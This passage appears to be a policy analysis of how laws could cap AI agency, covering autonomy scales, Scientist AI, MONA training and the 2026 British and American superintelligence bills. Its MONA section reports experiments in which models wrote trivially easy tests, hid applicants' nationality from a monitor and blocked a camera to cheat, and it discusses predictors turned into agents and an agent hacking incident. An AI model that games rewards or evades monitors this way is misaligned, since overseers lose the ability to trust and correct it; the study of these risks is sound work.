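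The scaffold's code also doesn't show how capable the model is, so the same scaffold gets the same score with a weak model as with the strongest model of 2026. Cihon and colleagues present their method as a complement to tests of running systems, and a legal cap would need both.

### Autonomy levels and the gap below the line

Numbered levels are easier to write into a law than five separate scores. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, traces such scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote control of undersea machines. The scheme uses the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its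 ability, and suggest that agents have certificates stating their level.

There is a good case for setting different standards for different degrees of agency. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues that a single standard would be either too strict for agents that follow a fixed workflow or too lenient for those that act independently.

But a legal line at any level creates a safe harbour just below it. Osmond and Jego give the example of regulators who reserve the term "agentic AI" for Levels 4 and 5, which exempts Level 3 agents. In a Level 3 agent, a single model plans and carries out many steps but does not persist afterwards. It already has the loop and tools that make agents risky.

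A developer could move an existing product below the legal threshold with very little work. At Feng and colleagues' third level, the agent leads the work and consults the user about expertise and preferences. If the law applied from the fourth level up, the developer of an agent that works alone all day could have it ask one question about the user's preferences each morning and argue that it now belonged at the third level. If the law applied only to the fifth level, a single request for approval at the end of the day might be enough to avoid it, even if users clicked "approve" without reading. A finer scale would narrow the gap, but developers would still aim for the highest score the law allowed.

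Feng and colleagues' scale rates autonomy by the user's role, but other scales start with how many kinds of task a system can automate, which is close to a measure of ability. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A law meant to cap autonomy could therefore become a capability threshold when regulators apply it.

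### Aguirre's combination of three properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre accepts that ability has to be part of the rule. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he would make the rules stricter the more of these properties a system has.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
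|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none of the three | No requirements | No requirements |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirements | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, with a kill switch nobody can remove |
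| 4 | Over 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ operations per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Developers of systems strong in all three properties would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they had taken all reasonable care. A developer could avoid this by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, that it used much less computation than the maximum, or that it was guaranteed to be safe and controllable. Aguirre expects most companies to choose one of these options, which would steer the industry away from the most dangerous combination without an outright ban.

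Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy covers systems that perform many-step tasks without significant human oversight and systems that "can easily be made to perform" them, so a developer couldn't avoid it by selling the model and the scaffold separately. But Aguirre also lists GPT-4 as not strongly autonomous, although anyone can run such a model in a loop with tools. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 did long tasks badly. If so, whether a model "can easily be made" autonomous depends on how capable it is, and autonomy is less separate from intelligence than the scheme suggests.

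Aguirre would keep many powerful "Tool AI" systems legal. The chapter *Engineering the future* gives as examples general question-answering systems, highly capable narrow systems, and combinations of components under human control. No component of such a combination would come close to human-level general intelligence, but the whole might be general and highly capable. A regulator would therefore have to classify the combination as a whole. Otherwise, a company could build a general agent from narrow systems and claim the exemption for each one.

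### Scoring the five test systems

The measures give different results for the five test systems, and the last two columns also depend on how a regulator treats small modifications.

| Test system | Actions between human checks | Agency inside the model | Autonomy of the scaffold | Aguirre's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | The moves of one game | The method doesn't apply | Low | 1 |
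| Chatbot | One answer | Unknown, and of little effect without tools | Low | 2, or 3 if adding tools is easy |
| Coding agent | Thousands | Probably high in persistence | High | 3 or 4 |
| Search-driven predictor | Thousands | Possibly low | High | 3 or 4 |
| Logistics optimiser | One plan a month | The method doesn't apply | Low | 1 |

The logistics optimiser fitted the 2024 definition of a long-term planning agent better than any other system. When agency is measured instead, it counts as nearly harmless, because it can only produce a plan for managers to act on. On this point, measuring agency is clearly better than measuring the planning horizon.

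A cap on actions would be strict for the coding agent. If the agent issues a command every ten seconds, a limit of 1,000 actions would require a human check about every two and three-quarter hours. With 100 subagents working at the same speed, the group would reach the limit in 100 seconds. The company would then have to use fewer subagents or employ people to approve work they didn't have time to read.

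The search-driven predictor takes as many actions as the coding agent, so Osogami's rule treats the two alike. The rule doesn't limit planning, because Osogami wouldn't count internal reasoning. The predictor could look hundreds of steps ahead before each action.

Boddy and Joseph's method could miss this system because the goal is in the search program, while the model only forecasts the results of each action. A probe of the model might find little persistence, or might detect the persistence of whichever programmer the model was imitating. Cihon and colleagues' method would give both agents high scores, but only after someone had combined the predictor with its scaffold. Before that, only Aguirre's wording, "can easily be made to perform", would cover the model.

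### Scientist AI

Bengio, Michael Cohen (the lead author of the 2024 proposal) and colleagues describe Scientist AI, a system with knowledge but no goals, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Its two parts are a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

The inference machine should weigh all plausible theories instead of relying on the best one. Suppose a user asks whether a new chemical process will cause an explosion. One theory has a probability of 70 per cent, and under it the chance of an explosion is 10 per cent. A rival theory has a probability of 30 per cent, and under it the chance is 60 per cent. The combined answer is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 25 per cent. A system that used only the likelier theory would answer 10 per cent and underestimate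 the danger.

Bengio and colleagues want a training objective whose single best solution is the correct probabilities given the data. More computation would bring the system closer to that solution, so it should become safer as it grows. In current models, by contrast, they see evidence that more training makes deception more likely.

A prediction can also influence the event it describes, as when a forecast affects an election. The system could answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world, which would prevent it from making its forecasts come true by publishing them.

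One intended use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail for ordinary agents. Before an agent acts, it would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit. An agent with such a guardrail is still an agent, so lawmakers who capped agency would have to decide whether to allow it a higher cap.

Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build the system. LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). It has since received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, The Korea Times reported in *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). By July 2026 it had a formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that monitors other models and blocks their actions, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's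 answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026). In November, Be Giant still described the honest AI as something researchers were building, so a legislature can't yet point to it as a proven replacement for the agents it might ban.

### Training that rewards only short steps

A less radical approach keeps reinforcement learning but removes the incentive to plan for distant rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed one such design at Google DeepMind, called MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval).

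Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the discounted sum of present and later rewards. MONA maximises only

r₀ + A

where r₀ is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Later rewards do not count, which is the same as setting the discount factor γ to 0. The agent can still learn to work towards distant goals, but only by steps whose value the overseer can see in advance. It gains nothing from an early move that prepares a later trick.

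Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments:

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so its measured reward was high and its code was poor. With MONA its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.
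- **Loan applications.** A language model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, past a monitor that looked for mentions of it. One summary described a Welsh applicant's finances more kindly than an English applicant's identical finances. With MONA the model achieved roughly the best score possible without using nationality.
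- **Blocks and a camera.** In a simple grid world, an agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and lost 0.01 points per move. A camera ended the game when it saw a block go in. With a long enough horizon, the agent used one block to obstruct the camera and then pushed both into the hole. The second point made this worthwhile as long as it took fewer than 100 extra moves. With MONA the agent pushed in one block, as intended.

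The last experiment is a small version of the situation in Cohen's argument about the camera and the card, and the cheating depended on the horizon as that argument predicts. All three settings were artificial, and the two with language models lasted only two steps. The experiments show that the method can work, but not how well it would work for an agent that runs for a day.

The most useful result for a legislature came from a variation on the loan experiment. The researchers based the overseer's approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model then made the decision. The model again learned to covertly encode nationality in its summary, even though it was trained to optimize only one step ahead. The short horizon did not prevent this because the approval depended on the later outcome.

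The earlier fix to the 2024 definition was to count the period covered by any forecast behind a reward. That change would also ban MONA, a safety technique that rewards short steps according to a forecast.

The statute would do better to regulate the source of the forecast. Farquhar and colleagues rank the options by safety. Near the safe end, an overseer judges whether an action looks useful without seeing what the agent does next. At the dangerous end, the overseer bases approval on the final result, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. A forecasting model trained on how the agent's own projects turned out would be close to that end. An inspector could check this from the reward code and the forecaster's training data. The distinction is less clear for human overseers, who also learn from seeing what worked.

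A statute would also have to define a step. If a developer called a whole day's work one step, MONA would change nothing within that day. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step smaller than anything in which the agent could do unacceptable damage, so the right size shrinks as agents become more capable. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a step, such as writing code that simply contains the expected answers.

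Developers have little reason to adopt MONA voluntarily. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for current systems, and they expect it to earn less reward than ordinary training almost by definition. Their example is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that top players first took for a blunder and that an overseer would probably not have approved.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

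A short search program, like the one around the search-driven predictor, can make Scientist AI or any other pure predictor act. If the system predicts success rates of 20, 50 and 70 per cent for three actions, the program takes the third. This works even if every answer is honest and the predictor has no goal of its own. Having the system answer as if it did not exist wouldn't prevent this, because the program needs only a prediction of what would follow if someone took the action.

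Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal and feeding back the observations that follow each action. They would prevent this with guardrails derived from Scientist AI itself, security around its use, and law. The guardrails can work while LawZero or another trusted operator runs the system. If someone steals the weights, or the operator publishes them, whoever obtains them can run the system without the guardrails.

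Programming a predictor to act as an agent is easier than making it a good agent. If a predictor chooses correctly 99 per cent of the time and any mistake is fatal to the task, it completes 100 steps only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it completes them 90 per cent of the time. A weak predictor therefore makes a poor agent, but the danger grows with accuracy, which Scientist AI is designed to achieve.

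Bengio and colleagues treat the conversion of non-agentic systems into agents mainly as misuse by bad actors. The essayist Gwern Branwen had argued in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that ordinary competition would lead to it, because a tool that waits for a person to approve each step is slower and less useful than one that acts. Branwen also argued that a system that can choose its own data, experiments and computations learns more than one that cannot, so agents should also become better at answering questions. If that is right, a company that kept its predictor passive would fall behind even at prediction. Scientist AI is partly an attempt to prove this wrong by designing good experiments through prediction alone.

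That use also makes conversion hard to detect. A biologist might ask Scientist AI which experiment to run, run it, enter the result and ask again. An automated laboratory could send the same questions in the same order with nobody involved. An operator who saw only the questions could not tell the two apart, except perhaps by how quickly the questions arrived.

A law could classify the predictor by what it could become, as some firearms laws classify weapons that are easy to convert. Aguirre's passive exemption takes this approach, since it covers only systems whose ability to act stays very limited "even under modest modification". A highly accurate Scientist AI would probably fail that test, although Aguirre names powerful passive question-answering systems among the products that should stay lawful. To keep such a Scientist AI lawful, the statute would have to license the operator as well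 as the design, with conditions on who holds the weights and what software may send the questions.

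## The British and American bills of 2026 to ban superintelligence and its precursors

In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence, a loose term for AI far more capable than people. Both bills also restrict precursors, meaning abilities, resources or lines of research that could lead to superintelligence. The bills mostly ban abilities, and only a few of their provisions concern how a developer builds or trains a system, whereas the 2024 proposal would have banned a way of building agents.

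Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, presented the British bill on 8 September, and the government has refused to back it. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the text and had a full draft of 42 clauses, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, by May 2026, though the version before Parliament may differ in detail. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published the day Sobel presented the bill, linked the bills in both countries to fears that increasingly powerful systems would escape human control.

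### A system that could defeat the state

Clause 3 of the British draft covers any AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This test concerns power over the state, whereas most definitions of superintelligence compare a machine's intelligence with a person's.

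This is more concrete than a comparison of intelligence, but "circumvent" is much weaker than "neutralise". An agent that could break into a water company's computers without leaving a trace would circumvent the police, and serious damage to the water supply might well count as damage to national security. On that reading, the ban would cover a good hacking agent. A court could instead read "circumvent" in light of the stronger words around it, so that the ban covered only systems able to overpower the authorities.

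Whether a system qualifies also depends on the state's defences. The same model could be unlawful while the government's networks are weak and become lawful once they are repaired. Proof would also be difficult. Nobody could safely show a court that a system can defeat the army, and Cohen's objection to simulated tests would apply to any safer demonstration. In practice, prosecutors would rely on the draft's rules about precursors.

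### Precursor skills

Clause 5 requires the Home Secretary to list four abilities in regulations as precursor skills:

- **Cyberattack** is gaining unauthorised access to computer systems.
- **Manipulation** is persuading or deceiving people into acts that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm. Expression that the European Convention on Human Rights protects does not count as such an act.
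- **Acquiring resources** is obtaining or directing enough money, credit or business income to pay for infrastructure, services or staff.
- **Developing dangerous technology** is designing, making, modifying or procuring technology that poses a substantial risk to the public. The examples include nuclear weapons, but also vehicles and robots that can cause physical harm.

A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise it "independently". It still counts as independent when people take part if their involvement is a formality, or if they only supply resources, provide access or carry out its instructions. Suppose an agent plans a break-in, tells an employee which device to plug in and asks the employee to approve each stage. If the employee approves without understanding the plan, the agent acts independently.

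This wording would stop a developer from relying on token human approvals, which numbered autonomy levels allow. Whether it applies depends on what the system could do alone, so a company that supervised its hacking agent at every step would still have an agent with the cyberattack skill if the agent could carry out attacks unsupervised.

### From banning a system to banning improvement

Clause 7 makes it a crime to develop superintelligence, or to facilitate its development, either intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. It defines "facilitate" very widely, to include any activity designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill. A company that deliberately trained a model to find security holes more reliably would therefore commit the offence, even if the model could never threaten the state. It could not defend itself by showing that it meant to help network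 defenders, because clause 7 rules out intended benefits as a defence to the intentional offence.

To prove recklessness, a prosecutor must show that there was a substantial risk that the activity could develop or facilitate superintelligence, and that the developer ignored that risk or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have stopped. Clause 8 presumes the substantial risk once a precursor skill has materially improved, so the trial would mostly concern the developer's conduct. If the developer had also broken the government's rules on precautions in a way connected with the risk, that breach would be enough to prove recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary.

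Much therefore depends on the words "material improvement". Clause 13 defines an improvement as material if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's capacity. That definition applies only to clause 13, although clauses 7 and 8 use the same words, and it gives no baseline for comparison. Suppose a British company's new model breaks into 40 per cent of a set of test networks. The company's previous model broke into 20 per cent, and an American rival's model already breaks into 60 per cent. The new model is a large improvement on its predecessor but no improvement on what customers can already buy. Compared with the same system before training, almost every useful model is an improvement, because an untrained model has no skills.

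The rule could also discourage developers from testing their models, since test results are the main evidence of improvement and a court must consider whether the developer ignored them. The draft partly compensates for this by letting inspectors run their own tests without the developer watching and barring the developer from keeping the detailed results. A self-reporting scheme would also protect developers who discovered an accidental improvement, as long as they had taken the required precautions.

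### What training may reward

Clause 13(4) is the part of the draft closest to a design rule. It requires the government to prescribe precautions that developers must take during training. Developers would have to filter out training data likely to improve a precursor skill. They would also have to ensure that training does not "reward or reinforce" behaviour that amounts to or contributes to such a skill.

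In clear cases, an inspector could apply this rule by reading the code that computes reward. For example, code that rewards a model for breaking into a server reinforces cyberattack, and code that rewards it for the profits of a simulated business reinforces the acquisition of resources.

"Contributing to" is much harder to apply. A programmer who repairs a security hole and an attacker who exploits it both have to find it first, so rewarding a model for repairs also improves its ability to attack. The draft addresses this problem by requiring developers to identify and manage abilities likely to carry over into precursor skills. A strict regulator could use these words to stop the reinforcement learning behind nearly every coding agent. But the draft also requires the government to explain to Parliament why the precautions restrict no more than the threats require, and to keep the burden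 in proportion to the risk.

The rule on reward restricts the subject of training but not its time horizon, so a developer could train an agent on year-long tasks that did not build any of the four skills. Cohen and colleagues would object that an agent with almost any long-term goal has reason to acquire money and computer access later. ControlAI could reply that such an agent would need the precursor skills to succeed, and that the rules on ability would then apply. That reply is reasonable if tests reveal the skills in time, but Cohen and colleagues reject that assumption.

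### Automated AI research

Both bills also restrict the use of AI to build better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement when each generation helps to build the next. The concern is that progress could become too fast for people to respond. If the first generation took 12 months to build and each later one took half as long as the one before, four generations would take 22.5 months, and the total would never reach 24 months however many followed. This is an extreme case, because real projects would run into other limits, such as the supply of chips.

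The British draft calls automated AI research an "accelerant", and clause 14 makes it an offence. The definition covers work towards enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". Its examples include choosing hypotheses, designing training methods, generating training data, changing reward mechanisms and designing AI chips. A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the research's aims or methods and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage.

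A researcher who asks a coding agent to speed up one function in a training program has set the aim, so the work is probably lawful. The agent could also lawfully propose 50 experiments if the researcher approved the list before any of them ran. If agents chose the experiments, ran them overnight and built on the results before anyone looked at them, the company would probably commit an offence.

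A company could try to comply by approving everything. Clause 5 disregards human involvement that is only a formality, but clause 6, which defines material autonomy, has no such rule. An employee who approved 50 research plans in a minute might therefore keep the project lawful. The draft also doesn't define "material stage", so a company could describe a month of experiments as one stage. Drafters could fix the first problem by repeating clause 5's wording in clause 6, but to fix the second they would need to limit how much work one approval can cover.

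Another weakness of clause 14 is that it punishes "activities", while the bill defines an accelerant as an objective, namely enabling AI systems to do research. A laboratory that builds a research agent is clearly pursuing that objective, but one that rents an agent from another company could argue that the supplier has already done the enabling. Defendants facing long prison sentences would try this argument, though a court would probably reject it because it would defeat the purpose of the clause.

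### British penalties and drafting errors

An individual who develops, facilitates, deploys or operates superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with further daily fines if it continued. The court would also have to order the forfeiture of the model, its training data and related hardware, and would normally have to order their destruction.

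Clause 18 applies the same penalties to automated AI research. Clause 14 sets no minimum size for the research, and the draft has no compute threshold that could exempt small projects. A doctoral student who let agents improve a tiny model overnight would therefore face the same maximum sentence as someone who built a superintelligence. A judge would presumably be lenient, but the student would still have committed the crime. The draft uses computing power only as a means of monitoring, by requiring designated suppliers to record who receives it and, as far as they know, for what purpose.

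Several cross-references in the draft are wrong:

| Provision | Error | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 6(3) | Defines material autonomy "for the purposes of subsection (3)", which is itself | The definition does not formally apply to the rule in subsection (2) |
| Clause 6(5) | Refers to regulations under subsection (5) instead of (4) | The stricter parliamentary procedure does not formally apply to new accelerants |
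| Clause 18 | Refers to an offence under clause 14(1) | Clause 14 has no numbered subsections |
| Clause 20(1) | Punishes an offence under clause 13(7) instead of 13(9) | The penalty refers to a minister's duty to review an assessment, and breaking the rules on precautions has no stated penalty |
| Clause 34(3) | Looks for the meaning of "reporting period" in clause 36 | The definition is in clause 35 |

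The errors in clause 6 probably arose because a subsection became paragraph (c) of the one before it, which shifted every later number by one. Judges can often work out what drafters meant, but they are more cautious when the result is a prison sentence. Parliament's drafters could correct these errors quickly.

A developer could also move abroad. The draft does not apply to work done wholly outside the United Kingdom, but it applies if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work happens there. It would therefore probably still cover a company with researchers in London and a data centre in Texas. A company that trained a model entirely in California could sell it to British customers even if the model was excellent at hacking, because the draft bans deploying superintelligence but not systems with precursor skills. The Home Secretary could still issue an emergency direction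 to a British operator if a skill posed a material risk to national security.

### The American definition

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September, in the Senate as S. 5493. The definition of superintelligence changed between those dates. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill they introduced covers systems that exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Both versions also cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

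The change from matching people to exceeding them matters for current models. OpenAI released Astra on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under the earlier wording, a prosecutor could have used that remark to argue that Astra matched people across a broad range of tasks. It is harder to prove that a model exceeds people in most tasks, but the new wording leaves a court to decide which people to compare it with and how to count domains. A model might write better contracts than the average adult but worse ones than a good lawyer. If a court split "law" into 50 kinds of legal task, it would also change the number of domains in which the model had to exceed people.

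An earlier American bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), used a similar definition for a less demanding purpose. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in 2025. Its definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance, according to CongressDocket, a website that summarises bills. Long-term autonomous operation resembles the long horizon in the 2024 proposal, but it describes what a system can do rather than what its developer built it to prefer.

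MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) explains that S. 2938 would require developers to give information about their systems to a new evaluation programme at the Department of Energy before deploying them. The duty would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer that deployed one without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegiSletter's *S. 2938*. The bill would not ban superintelligence, but the programme would study whether it was likely to arise and propose responses, including possible nationalisation. A vague definition of superintelligence does limited damage in this bill because officials would use it to decide what to study, whereas the definition in the Sanders-Casar bill would determine who could go to prison.

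### The American precursors

The Sanders-Casar bill restricts systems that are still well short of superintelligence. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, as Del Schlangen reported in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them identify five:

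- the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- the capacity to get round restrictions and hack into computers
- the capacity to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity to modify its own functions

The phrase "could lead to" sets no minimum probability and no time limit. Better memory or faster chips could lead to superintelligence. If the list of six examples is complete, the phrase adds little to it. If the examples are only illustrations, a court would have to decide which other characteristics the phrase covers.

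The American bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying, including inside a company, a system that displays even one of these characteristics. This goes much further than the British draft, which allows a system to have a precursor skill but makes it an offence to improve that skill. Under the American bill, someone who had downloaded a capable open model would possess it, and an investor who bought new shares in its developer might be funding it.

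The criminal penalties would apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. Individuals could receive up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, explains this as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter.

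Separately, the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Developers of advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. A later Congress could therefore prolong the pause by not funding posts at the department.

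### Does the American bill already cover today's models?

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw the systems that leading laboratories have already built. Much of the evidence comes from the sponsors, whose September press release said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both abilities as precursors, and either one is enough for a system to be banned. The claim about hacking would be hard to dispute, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months before the press release.

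For research, the best evidence is an estimate that METR published on 5 November 2026. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to the use of AI in Anthropic's research. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for more than half of the increase, AI alone raised the pace by more than 50 per cent. A prosecutor could reasonably call that great acceleration.

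Anthropic could point out that METR measured how fast models improved on certain tasks, not how fast researchers work. The estimate also describes a whole company that uses many models, while the bill applies to each system separately, so a prosecutor would have to show how much one model contributed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the prosecutor would need to obtain it independently.

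Reason points out that the word "automate" avoids these difficulties because it applies without any measure of speed. But it could also cover the simple programs engineers have used for years to try hundreds of training settings and keep the best, since these automate a piece of AI research. If automating a piece is enough, the bill bans software that nobody considers dangerous. If a system has to automate the whole process, the bill may not cover any current model. The British draft handles this better because it applies only to AI systems that carry out research "to a substantial extent" and with material autonomy.

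Developers might also argue that a model trained to refuse harmful requests does not "display" an ability to hack. The argument is weak where the bill refers to a capacity, since a person who refuses to pick a lock may still be able to. But if the test results came from a version without the usual safeguards, as some of Anthropic's do, a court would need to decide whether that version and the product are the same system.

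Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of the technology's potential for medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. The pause would indeed not cover all AI, because it applies only above a compute threshold. The reach of the ban on precursors is much less clear, because it has no compute threshold in the published descriptions and its wording covers even a small model that can deceive a person.

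The sponsors and their supporters would probably accept a ban that covers some current models, because they think development has already gone too far. Sanders argues that if the leaders of AI companies admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced systems. Casar objects that these companies now make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk, which no other industry is allowed to do. Some employees of those companies agree. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department of AI* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". In Britain, Miotti argues on behalf of ControlAI that governments should act before another "warning shot" (*Governments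 Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026).

These arguments for stopping early justify a margin of safety below superintelligence, but they don't justify leaving developers to guess where that margin begins. The Alliance for Secure AI, a sympathetic group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but called for "a more measured approach". A defendant would also challenge the least clear parts of the bill as unconstitutionally vague. The bill is unlikely to reach a court soon, since Cappelletti gives it little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress.

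### A separate ban on recursive self-improvement

In November 2026, Casar proposed a narrower law. The day after METR published its estimate, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In an interview released on 11 November, Casar called a "skinny bill" on the subject a priority for the next Congress and thought some Republicans might support it. When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill. But that bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once, according to Reason, and does not define it.

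Congress could pass a narrower bill that takes only the research precursor from the larger one and bans any system able to automate AI research. This would be a capability threshold, so it would apply to a general coding agent with that ability even if every customer used it to write accounting software. The narrower bill would then cover almost as many leading models as the full one.

The British approach of regulating research activity would be narrower. Companies could keep their coding agents and would break the law only by letting those agents direct AI research without approval. Inspectors could check the companies' approval records, computer permissions and experiment logs. This evidence is much easier to obtain than proof that a model could defeat the army, but almost all of it belongs to the companies.

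A third version would cover only closed loops, in which a system helps create its own successor. This best fits the ordinary meaning of recursive self-improvement, but it would also be the easiest version to design around. Two companies could use their agents to improve each other's models, or one company could have two model families improve each other. A statute that counted these arrangements as one loop would have to define the loop by what passes between the systems, such as training data, code and research results. Because companies constantly publish and copy research, it would then be hard to say where the loop ends.

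The most promising of the three is the rule on activity, with two changes to the British wording. It should disregard approvals that are only a formality and exempt research below some level of compute, so that students and small laboratories do not risk life imprisonment. The exemption would bring back a compute threshold, with its known weaknesses, but only to set the lower limit of a rule that is mainly about conduct.

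### How few of the triggers concern design

Sorting the main triggers by the kind of fact they depend on gives this result:

| Bill | Trigger | Kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| British | Adapts its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify | Design |
| British | Can damage national security by defeating the authorities | Ability |
| British | Has, or improves in, one of four precursor skills | Ability |
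| British | Contents of training data | Training process |
| British | Behaviour that training rewards | Training process |
| British | Automated AI research with material autonomy | Research activity |
| British | Supply of computing power | Resources, for monitoring only |
| American | Exceeds human performance in most domains | Ability |
| American | Can disempower or destroy humanity | Ability |
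| American | Can automate AI research, hack, deceive or help design weapons | Ability |
| American | Can modify its own functions | Ability, and partly design |
| American | Training with 10²⁵ or more operations | Training compute |

The first design trigger comes from the British definition of an AI system and has little effect, since nearly every system that learns from data meets it. For the self-modification trigger in the American bill, an inspector could read a scaffold's code to see whether the agent has permission to change its own instructions, tools or weights. The result would depend on what counts as a function. A broad reading would include almost every agent with memory, since an agent that saves notes behaves differently the next day, while a reading limited to changes in the weights would exclude most products. Because the bill refers to a capacity, a prosecutor could also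 argue that a strong coding agent has the trait even without permission, since it could rewrite its own scaffold if given access.

Neither bill mentions planning horizons or reward maximisation, so a developer cannot avoid them by replacing reinforcement learning with another method that produces the same abilities. Both could still become outdated, because a skill that seems a distant warning sign when a legislature votes may be an ordinary product feature a year later. The British draft lets ministers add skills by regulation, but its four original skills are compulsory, so only Parliament could remove one.

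### Applying the bills to the five test systems

| Test system | British draft | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | No precursor skill | Probably lawful |
| Chatbot | Possibly manipulation | Unlawful if it can deceive people |
| Coding agent | Probably cyberattack: lawful to use, risky to improve | Unlawful |
| Search-driven predictor | As for the coding agent, once it has its search program | Unlawful |
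| Logistics optimiser | Probably not an AI system | Probably lawful |

The bills treat the coding agent and the search-driven predictor alike because the two systems have similar abilities, even though only one learned from reward. This is the bills' main advantage over a ban on reinforcement learning. Even the British rule on training probably applies to both, because it extends to "other optimisation processes" and a model that learns to predict records of hackers at work is learning their behaviour.

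The draft also covers conversion. A bare predictor cannot hack anything independently, but a customer who adds a search program to make it better at hacking materially improves a precursor skill and commits the offence. The predictor's developer may also be liable for recklessly facilitating this, if a reasonable developer would have foreseen it and stopped. It is less clear whether a customer who adds the same program to write accounting software commits the offence, because the system's hacking ability improves just as much.

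The American bill extends to the chatbot that the 2024 definition excluded, because any fluent chatbot can tell a convincing lie when a user asks for one, perhaps as part of a game. Under the British draft, the chatbot would have the manipulation skill only if it could talk people into acts likely to cause serious harm. Its training would still need attention, because raters who prefer persuasive answers may reward the techniques that manipulation requires.

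The logistics optimiser, which fitted the 2024 definition best, nearly escapes both bills because engineers wrote its equations by hand and so specified in advance how it responds to new prices. If a court nevertheless called it an AI system, it could acquire two of the British draft's precursor skills without any change to its code. The optimiser directs enough money to build warehouses, and it buys lorries, which can cause physical harm. It would not do these things independently while managers reviewed its plans, but it could if they began to sign the plans without reading them.

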